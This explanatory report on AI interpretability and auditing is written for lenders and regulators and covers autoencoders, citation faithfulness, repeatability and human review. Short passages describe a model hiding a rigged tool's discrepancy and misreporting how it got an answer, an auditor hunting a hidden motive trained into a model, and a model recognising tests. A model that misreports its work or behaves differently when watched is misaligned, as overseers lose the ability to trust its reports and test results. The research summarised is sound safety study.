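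Goel and colleagues then gave a language model ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to pick the one in each group that would change the output. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking would average 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when given only the passages in which each feature was strongest. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the words and later features that each feature promoted. Ten groups is a small sample, but a supplier's list of feature labels is poor evidence of what caused an output.

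Autoencoders also lose information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that when researchers replaced the activations at one layer with a then-leading autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions usually became about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power.

A simple probe is usually better than a sparse autoencoder for detecting a known property. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that linear probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, particularly for kinds of request absent from the training data. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows which property to look for.

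Some researchers now doubt that these added tools are always necessary. Many researchers had turned to autoencoders because single *neurons*, the network's individual units, seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

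### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* traces one output back through the internal features that contributed to it. Researchers build one in five steps:

1. Train a *transcoder*, which imitates what a layer does to its input while using only a few features at a time.
2. Run the prompt and record which features are active.
3. Use gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.
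4. Discard the weak connections and draw the rest as a diagram.
5. Suppress or replace features in the original model to see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

Without the first step, tracing connections between a sparse autoencoder's features can produce diagrams too large for anyone to use, because each feature typically combines very many neurons (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*).

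In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An attribution graph of the model's computation linked Dallas to features for Texas, and those features to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step.

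The same researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A graph also depends on a transcoder that imitates the original model imperfectly, so it has the weaknesses of any surrogate. The lender could not expect a complete graph of how its model turned 40 pages of bank statements into a refusal.

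### Translating activations into text

The newest tools describe activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the difference between the original activation and the reconstruction.

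The measure of success is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstructions reproduce, as in the fidelity figure for the lender's surrogate. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the copies were trained on summaries written by another model, and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. A high score does not guarantee that the text is true. The texts often made false claims about the model's input, and the rate stayed roughly the same during training even as the reconstructions improved. One text quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

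A reader can catch that kind of error by checking the prompt, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

They also tested the texts by intervening on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the text suggested that it planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then stopped using "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the intervention succeeded only about half the time. The plan seems to have influenced the output, though the text may have captured only part of the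 plan.

The tool has been most useful for deciding where to look. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's texts referred to Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Those examples are much stronger evidence of the cause than the texts that prompted the search.

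In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to calculate a sum with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so the user got the right number but a misleading account of where it came from. The texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

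Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The new tool helped, but an auditor that misses the motive at least 85% of the time cannot certify that a model has no hidden motive.

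The texts also showed signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in use, which matters to anyone relying on test results. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the signs generally became less common. They caution that the percentages are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly the model expects to be tested.

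An *activation oracle* answers a specific question about an activation rather than describing it generally. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a method in which researchers replace marker tokens in a prompt with activations and add a question in ordinary language. This is convenient, but the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%, and the oracles sometimes confidently made up answers.

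The computation required limits both the research and its use. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use one on every token of a document longer than about 10,000 tokens. A lender with long applications would have to choose which passages to examine and could miss the important one.

### A change of priorities

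In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted its focus from explaining models completely to work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey explains that models' mechanisms have proved difficult to explain completely, while translating activations into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on such tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

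Anthropic has full access to its models and employs specialists to study them. If even Anthropic does not yet treat interpretability tools as its main safeguard, a customer should not accept a vendor's interpretability findings as the only evidence that a model is safe.

### Does internal evidence improve an audit report?

Internal evidence is useful to an auditor only if the auditor can judge whether it is relevant. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this with 60 passages from laws and other policy documents. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote 600 reports, one on each passage under each of ten conditions. The conditions used the same instructions and differed only in the supporting evidence.

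The ordinary evidence consisted of extracts from the passage with short notes. The internal evidence described the activations of another small model, Gemma 2 2B, using tools such as sparse autoencoders. In one condition, Yoo swapped in internal evidence from a different passage without telling the model that wrote the reports. Human reviewers scored the reports from four of the conditions on a scale from 1 to 5, where a high score is good except in the last column:

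| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal evidence alone made the reports less useful and less well grounded in the passage. Reports given both kinds of evidence were slightly more useful than those given only ordinary evidence, but they drew on about 23 pieces of evidence instead of 3, which may explain the difference. The misuse scores exaggerate the contrast with ordinary evidence because they mainly concern internal evidence, which the reports given only ordinary evidence did not have.

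The most worrying result came from the irrelevant evidence, which reports cited almost as often as the right internal evidence (9.65 citations per report, compared with 10.13). Of the 60 reports written with irrelevant evidence, 39 were largely correct about the passage but seriously misused the evidence, and only 3 of those 39 included a warning that it was weak. A reader who checked only the conclusions would probably have accepted most of these reports.

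Yoo also tested which of Gemma's activations affected its answers by copying activations from a run on an intact question into a run on a corrupted one. For questions about whether a rule was an obligation, activations at two layers partly restored the correct answer, but none did when the prompt was worded differently. The reports nevertheless cited broad labels such as "transparency" as if they explained the model's behaviour.

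The study was narrow. A small language model wrote the reports, so human auditors might do better. The task was to interpret a passage that already contained the answer, and internal evidence could be more valuable in an audit of the model itself. But an organisation that gives such evidence to reviewers, human or automated, could easily run the same check by including evidence from the wrong case in a few files and counting how many reviewers notice.

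### When only the vendor can look inside

Many organisations use a language model through a vendor's interface, which accepts and returns text. They cannot read or change the model's activations, so they usually cannot run any of these methods and have to rely on what the vendor reports.

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has more options for examining it. Anthropic has released ready-made autoencoders for several open models, along with the code to train them. But findings about an open model do not carry over to a vendor's model, even if the two give similar answers.

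Suppose the vendor tells the lender that probes found no sign that the model uses applicants' sex. The lender should ask which version the vendor tested, whether the test cases resembled loan applications, how often the probes were wrong, and whether changing the activations changed any recommendations. It should also ask for the results of the same tests with random directions. If the answers are good, the lender can report that its vendor ran a credible test, but it cannot claim to have confirmed the result itself. It can still repeat its hint experiment through the vendor's ordinary interface, this time changing only first names from men's to women's.

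## What do records, source citations and repeat tests show in place of an explanation?

A lender that uses a language model through a vendor's interface cannot examine the model's activations, but it can save the inputs and outputs, check the documents the model cites, and run the same loan application again. Records help an investigator find out what happened, citations let a reader check a statement against its source, and repeat tests show whether the same application gets the same result again. The lender can do all of this well and still not know why the model refused a particular applicant.

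### What a record must hold

Suppose the applicant complains six months after the refusal. By then the vendor has updated the model, the lender has rewritten its prompt, and the loan officer has forgotten the case. Bhargavi Vepuri, who works for an insurer, lists what an organisation needs to have kept in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Explainable AI Isn't Enough in Insurance*. It is one practitioner's opinion and not a legal standard, but it adapts easily to the lender:

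| What to keep | What it settles later |
|---|---|
| The application and broker's notes, exactly as the model received them | Whether the model had the right facts |
| The passages that the system retrieved, such as clauses of the lending policy | Which version of the policy applied |
| The model version, full prompt and settings | Whether anyone can rerun the case |
| Each tool call and the reply to it, such as a credit check | Where a wrong figure came from |
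| The automatic checks that ran, and their results | Whether a control failed or never ran |
| The model's output, and who approved, changed or overrode it | Who made the decision, and with what authority |
| The letter that the lender sent, and any later correction | What the applicant was told |

The lender should save copies of documents instead of links, because a link to "the current lending policy" will soon lead to a different policy. These records will probably be stored in several systems, so they also need a shared case number that lets someone put them in order. PDPC adds that organisations should store such records in a way that prevents alteration.

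Vepuri warns that excessive logging creates privacy and security risks and can hide the useful evidence among millions of trivial events. PDPC suggests that organisations decide how much to record based on how likely and severe the harm could be, how far they have already tried out the system, and what their industry's regulators need.

### Why a full record is not an explanation

*Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board by the Spanish outsourcing association AEPROSER, uses "reconstructibility" to mean the ability to recover the chain from data and models to the people responsible. It distinguishes this from explainability, and a system can have either one without the other. In Vepuri's example, an insurer's system outputs an explanation that it sent a claim for review because the claim did not match the policy record. The explanation may be true, but an auditor wouldn't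 know from it which version of the policy the system consulted, whether the mismatch was only a formatting difference, or whether a reviewer agreed.

The lender's file, by contrast, can contain every item in the table and still not show whether the debt or the branch manager's remark led to the refusal.

*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), an article by the law firm Debevoise, draws a useful distinction between *process explainability* and *rationale explainability*. Process explainability covers the steps that people and software took, and good records provide it. Rationale explainability covers the main factors behind the output, which US credit law requires a lender to state. Records alone don't identify those factors, but they make it possible to look for them. With the saved input, prompt and model version, the lender can remove the manager's remark and run the case again. It can't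 do this if the vendor has retired that version, so it should find out how long the vendor keeps old versions available.

Agents make records both more important and harder to keep. An agent might request a credit file, read bank statements, calculate what the applicant can afford, and send the letter. If it fetches the file of someone else with the same name, every later step can still look sensible. The log therefore has to preserve the order of the steps and what the agent read at each one, since a web page or an account balance may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

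Rerunning an agent is a poor way to find out what it did if nobody recorded its steps. If each of 20 steps independently has a 99% chance of coming out the same way, the whole sequence has only about an 82% chance of repeating. When several agents work together, the log should also show what each agent passed to each of the others. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* reports that Singapore has expanded its guidance on the risks of multi-agent systems.

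A log also doesn't stop an agent from doing something it shouldn't. Vepuri recommends limiting which tools the agent can use and how much money it can move, and having a way to halt or reverse its actions.

### A source that supports the answer, and a source the model used

Many organisations use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to a language model's prompt. The model usually cites these passages in its answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the cited passage supports the statement. A correct citation is also *faithful* if the passage helped cause the model to make the statement.

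Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and one of the retrieved passages says that it is Berlin. The model may take the answer from the passage, or it may answer from what it learned in training and then cite the passage. Wallat and colleagues call the second case *post-rationalisation*. The two answers would look identical, and a reader who checked the citation would find that it supports the answer in both cases.

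It is easier to measure whether a source supports a statement, because this only requires reading the source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 research tasks in which the share of claims supported by the cited page ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. On another benchmark, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims had support in a different page that the answer cited elsewhere, or in a page that the search returned but the answer never cited.

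Requiring exact quotations makes checking faster. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models backed their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations from the source. On the most generous count, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 59.7% of its claims and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 100%. Even a perfect score does not show that the quoted source was suitable. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that a real source can support a claim and still be out of date or concern a different population from the reader's.

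Measuring whether a model used a source requires an experiment. Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built to answer from documents, answer questions using five retrieved passages. They then copied a short phrase from each answer into another passage and asked again. The phrase added no new information, so if the model switched its citation to the altered passage, the wording was probably the cause. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% if it came from a random document.

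Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 7B, and counted all the answers. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers inserted four words from that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the plot summary instead. Citations moved like this for 9.1% to 14.8% of cited sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, but for 2.9% on a set based on web text. A supplier that quotes a single rate should therefore say what kind of documents it tested.

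The researchers also ran the test without the planted words as a control. In one version, they planted words in passages that the answer already cited for some other sentence. Between 79% and 90% of the new answers cited those passages somewhere, compared with all of the answers in the control, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that their main result could instead show the model following instructions. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage contained the words after the change, so citing it could count as doing what the prompt said. They did not check the flagged cases by hand to see which reading fits better. The test also detects only citations that move, so an unmoved citation may be unfaithful too. They found no sign that rewarding correct answers solves the problem. Of three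 search agents that developers had trained this way from the same model, none cited detectably more faithfully, and one did slightly worse.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a more direct test, which removes one piece of information at a time, samples four new answers without it, and checks whether the original answer depended on it. The test counts a source as having no influence if the source only confirms what the model would have answered anyway.

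The documents a model cites can differ sharply from those that affect its output when removed. *ProvenAI* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited exactly the two documents it should have. Removing one of those documents had only a weak effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations.

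The lender can test a policy clause that the model cites, such as a limit on repayments, by deleting it and running the application several times, as it would for a quotation from the application. If the model still refuses, it may have learned a similar limit in training, or another retrieved document may repeat the rule, in which case the lender should remove both passages. If the result changes, the lender still has to check that it would not have changed with the clause in place.

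### Why the same application can get different results

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, and the software converts these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the raw score of token i, the sum covers all the tokens, and T is a setting called the *temperature*. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose that only "Refuse" and "Approve" are serious candidates for the next token, and that the score for "Refuse" is higher by 1:

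| Temperature | Refuse | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% |
| 0 (always take the top token) | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, this applicant has about a one in four chance of approval each time the lender runs the application. At 0, refusal is certain, even with the same model and scores. A lender can therefore make its system look more consistent by lowering the temperature, without having any better grounds for refusing this applicant. If the model writes a reasoning trace first, a different word early in the trace can lead to a different recommendation.

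Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical results. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total, and a vendor's servers may use a different order when they are busy. That small difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The vendor may also update the model without changing its name.

### What an unbroken run of results proves

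To test repeatability, the lender could pick 300 past applications at random, run each twice with the same model version, prompt and settings, and count the pairs with different recommendations. It should compare the recommendations, not the wording, because two differently worded refusals have the same outcome.

If the true rate of change is p, the chance that none of the 300 recommendations changes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is about 4.9% at a rate of 1%, and lower at higher rates. If none changes, the lender can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. For a test with no changes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of comparisons, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 comparisons. If two of the 300 recommendations had changed, the upper limit would be about 2.1%.

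Even with this result, a lender with 10,000 applications a year could have a rate of 0.9%, and 90 applicants would get a different recommendation on a second run. The result also applies only to applications like those in the sample. If the lender starts accepting self-employed applicants, or if the sample contained few cases near the borderline, the lender needs another test. The comparisons must also be independent. Running 30 applications ten times each does not count as 300 comparisons, because one application could account for many of the changes.

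A low average can also hide a few applicants whose result depends largely on chance. Suppose 1 in 100 applicants has the 73% chance of refusal in the table and everyone else always gets the same result. Two runs for such an applicant will agree about 61% of the time, and there is about a 31% chance that all 300 pairs in the test will match. The lender would do better to pick out likely borderline cases and run each one 20 times, which would almost certainly reveal an applicant whose result varies this much. It also needs a rule for handling these cases, such as sending them to a loan officer. PDPC similarly advises organisations to plan how they will handle decisions that don't repeat.

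A system that is consistently wrong can still pass a repeatability test. For example, a credit model that treats every monthly income as an annual one will refuse the same well-paid applicants every time. PDPC's *Developing MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021) nonetheless grouped repeatability with explainability under the heading of understanding how a model reaches a decision. The AI Verify Foundation's later *AI Verify Sample Report*, for a credit risk model, lists the two as separate principles, which is clearer.

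*Reproducibility* is a higher standard. PDPC uses the word to mean that an independent team can get the same results from the organisation's documentation. Checking this also tests the records, because the team will fail if the lender did not record a setting. The check still would not catch the error with monthly incomes.

### Changing the input, or the model

A *sensitivity test* changes the input slightly and measures how the output responds. The lender can first make changes that should not affect the output, such as reordering the bank statements or writing a date differently. It can then make changes that should affect the output in a known direction. If an applicant's debt falls and nothing else changes, a recommendation to approve should not become a refusal. IAIS suggests that insurers could define the expected outcomes before they see the test results, which prevents staff from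 inventing a justification for whatever the model does.

These tests come closer to an explanation than repetition does, because each one shows something about what affects the output. They would also have a good chance of exposing the income error, since an applicant shouldn't need their income multiplied by 12 to be approved. But changing one thing at a time can miss combinations. For example, the lender's original formula approves the low-income, high-debt applicant only if both income and debt improve, so a tester who changed them separately might conclude that neither affected the decision.

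The lender can also compare its language model with a simpler model, such as a scorecard. Suppose it runs 1,000 applications through both, and they disagree on 60. Those 60 are a sensible place to start looking for errors, and staff can read the scorecard's points to see what it would have decided and why. As with a surrogate, the points do not explain the language model's decisions, even where the two models agree. Agreement also doesn't prove that a decision was right, since developers may have built both models from the same faulty records.

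Rudin proposes that organisations report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Similarly, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could require developers to justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler models in scenarios with substantially different inputs.

### When supervisors might accept less explanation

PDPC's 2020 framework lists explainability, "or repeatability, when using models that are not easily explained", among the measures essential enough for most organisations to build into their use of AI to some degree. It also encourages organisations to consider telling consumers why an AI-assisted decision affected them and giving them a way to contest it, so an organisation that did no more than document its repeat tests would have followed only part of the advice.

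IAIS suggests that insurers also document the guardrails or human oversight they use when a system is too complex to explain adequately. If the risk is high, they could consider a simpler model instead. It also suggests designing systems to fail safely or pass the case to a person when conditions are unfamiliar. Customers are still entitled to an explanation. For high-risk uses, IAIS considers it particularly important that insurers explain the factors that determined the outcome of a claim or complaint, and insurers remain accountable for doing so whatever tools they use.

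Pérez-Cruz and colleagues go further and propose *explainability waivers*. A supervisor could let a bank or insurer use a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use is. The firm would also need safeguards, which could include:

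- frequent repeatability tests, some of them by third parties;
- continuous monitoring of outputs;
- stronger data governance and human oversight;
- circuit breakers, which automatically stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions.

If using a model could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm should be ready to stop using it quickly should its performance prove faulty. Supervisors might let banks use complex models to calculate the capital they must hold only for certain kinds of exposure, or might set a stricter minimum on the results.

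This trade-off is reasonable where the main danger is financial loss, because monitoring and circuit breakers can limit losses that nobody can fully explain. It would be hard to administer, though, because a supervisor would have to judge whether a shortfall is "limited" and, according to the same paper, there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. A large language model's shortfall might well be too great to qualify. The waivers are also only a proposal in an occasional paper, so no firm can rely on them.

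### Should validation replace explanation?

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, argue that regulators have focused too much on explanation and should make validation a central requirement. They use "validation" to mean establishing that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They point out that explanations can mislead people and give them unjustified confidence in a bad model. Because validation is based on results, an organisation can apply it to a model of any complexity. A patient might reasonably prefer an unexplainable diagnostic tool that thorough tests have shown to be accurate over one that gives clear reasons but is often wrong.

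Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel divide systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable, and consider a system that is neither to be the most dangerous. Their example is a credit-scoring system that penalises some groups because of incomplete or biased data. Without explanations, the people affected cannot find the source of the bias or challenge it. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel therefore want developers to invest in explainability where the cost is reasonable and the benefits are significant, and warn that validation must not become an excuse for opacity. Their argument for adding validation does not justify dropping explanations.

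The main objection to replacing explanation with validation is that validation describes a whole set of decisions, not an individual applicant's. If 97% of 10,000 decisions are correct, 300 are wrong, and a refused applicant cannot tell from the 97% whether theirs is among them. If the lender gave a specific reason, such as a default in 2023, the applicant might see that the default belongs to someone else. Validation is also weakest for refused applicants, the people most likely to complain, because a lender finds out whether the borrowers it approved repaid their loans but rarely learns whether the applicants it refused would have done so.

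Debevoise give a different reason for asking less of AI, which is that human decisions are not fully explainable either. A loan officer may not know how much their view of the economy affected a refusal, and the law doesn't require them to give the exact weight of every factor. This is a good argument against demanding a complete account of a model's inner workings, but a weaker one for excusing a lender from giving the main reasons. The comparison with human reviewers assumes that a machine can identify the two factors that weighed most heavily. This is difficult for a language model, and Debevoise also say that such a model's own account of its output is almost certainly inaccurate.

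So even if a supervisor granted the lender a waiver, the lender would still owe a refused applicant in the United States specific and accurate reasons. It could limit the language model to work that does not decide applications, such as sorting incoming documents. Or it could follow another of IAIS's suggestions and use the language model only to challenge a simpler model. A readable scorecard would then make each decision and supply the reasons, and the language model would flag cases that looked wrong. If a loan officer overturned an approval because of a flag, the scorecard's points would no longer explain the outcome, and the officer would have to record the reasons for the refusal at the time.

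## Do explanations help people catch errors?

A lender that sends doubtful cases to a loan officer relies on the officer to notice when the model is wrong. Many organisations justify a system by saying that a person reviews every output with the help of an explanation. Researchers have tested this safeguard by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Explanations have usually helped less than their designers hoped, and in some experiments they made people worse at catching errors.

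### What a reviewer adds

For a yes-or-no decision, the accuracy of the model and the reviewer together depends on three rates:

combined accuracy = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the share of the model's recommendations that are right, f is the share of those right recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overturns, and c is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. A reviewer with a low c follows the model when it is wrong, which researchers call *over-reliance* or automation bias. A reviewer with a high f rejects good advice.

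Suppose the lender's model is right about 95% of 10,000 applications, so it makes 500 errors. Without explanations, the loan officers correct 70% of the errors and overturn 2% of the right recommendations. With explanations they agree with the model more often, so the figures fall to 40% and 0.4%:

| | Model errors that remain | New errors by officers | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 150 | 190 | 340 |
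| With explanations | 300 | 38 | 338 |

The officers miss twice as many of the model's errors when they see explanations. Combined accuracy is 96.6% with or without explanations, so a study that measured only combined accuracy would show no effect. An organisation that presents human review as a check on its model therefore needs to know c, which cannot be worked out from combined accuracy alone.

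Review can also add more errors than it removes. If the officers corrected 70% of the model's errors but overturned 4% of its right recommendations, there would be 530 errors, more than the model makes by itself.

### Are mistakes easier to spot in a readable model?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear formula with either two or eight features. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people could see the formula.

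The researchers showed participants an invented apartment last, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction for this apartment was much too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who could not, even though the figure for bathrooms was on their screens. A second experiment, with 750 participants and lower prices, had the same result.

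People did understand the formula, and those who saw the two-feature version were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, even though most people would have done better by copying the model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates. People who could see the formula were better at correcting its mistakes than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people also saw a note pointing out unusual apartment layouts, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

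The third experiment also used a measure that suits reviewers who work with amounts:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

If an officer thinks an applicant can afford £400 a month, the model's estimate is £600 and the officer settles on £500, the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight near 1 on cases where the model is badly wrong would clearly indicate over-reliance. Without the first estimate, nobody could tell whether an officer whose final figure was close to the model's had deferred to it or had agreed with it from the start.

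The participants were recruited online from the general public. Loan officers know far more about loans than most people know about Manhattan property. Still, a lender that replaces a black box with a scorecard cannot assume that its officers will notice the scorecard's mistakes.

### Why explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Many earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI outperformed people in every one they reviewed. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them judge its advice.

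Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. One group worked without the AI, another saw its recommendation and how confident it was, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

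On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. When people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they reached 89%, so they were catching some of the AI's mistakes and avoiding some of their own. With highlights added, they reached 88%. No form of explanation significantly improved combined accuracy on any task.

The average hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations for the logic questions most resemble a language model's rationale, because one of the researchers had written a plausible argument for every option, right or wrong. A loan officer who reads a fluent argument for a mistaken refusal is in much the same position as a participant who read an argument for a wrong answer.

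The book reviews were an exception. There, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because people could easily see most of its mistakes for themselves.

People's opinions were a poor guide to whether the explanations worked. In the beer-review task, 70% of people who saw the most carefully prepared explanations said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A supplier could truthfully report that reviewers like its explanations without any evidence that the explanations help them catch more errors.

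Participants in these experiments learned after each answer whether they had been right, and they earned a bonus for doing better than the AI. Most jobs give reviewers less favorable conditions in these respects. A loan officer, for example, may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults.

### Do experts do better?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. The clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written cases with chest X-rays, and some cases included a model's prediction. Half the clinicians also saw an image that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports 572 participants, and the study's main results cover the 457 who completed at least one case.

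Jabbour and colleagues found that an ordinary model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their accuracy without AI. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce that harm.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these explanations showed the bias by highlighting irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An explanation can therefore be faithful enough to expose a fault and still fail as a safeguard if the reviewer doesn't recognise what it means or act on it.

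Other medical studies measure smaller effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a map of the influential pixels. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was too small to distinguish from chance. The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias, and some of those measured trust or satisfaction instead of accuracy.

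Results are more encouraging for language models that write out their reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment with 101 physicians. One group had no AI advice, and the others received a language model's diagnosis alone, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The physicians who saw the reasoning were the most accurate on average. But each group had 30 people or fewer, and the physicians could have been more accurate without catching more of the model's errors.

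The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which covered 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference to this.

### When explanations do help

An explanation is most useful when checking it takes much less effort than doing the whole task. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the suggested route easy to check. When checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze, people had little reason to check it.

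The lender can apply the same test to its reasons. An officer can check "The applicant defaulted on a loan in March 2023" against the credit file in a minute. Checking "The applicant's spending shows signs of financial stress" against the bank statements could take an hour, and an officer with 60 cases to review in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. Requiring the model to quote its evidence makes checking faster, but it only helps officers catch errors in what the model quoted. An officer who confirms the default may still miss that the model did not account for a recent pay rise.

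The apartment experiments also suggest that officers could record their own view before they see the model's output, and that software could flag applications with unusual combinations of features. Both changes take effort or money, so a lender might ask officers to record their view first only for large loans and cases near the threshold.

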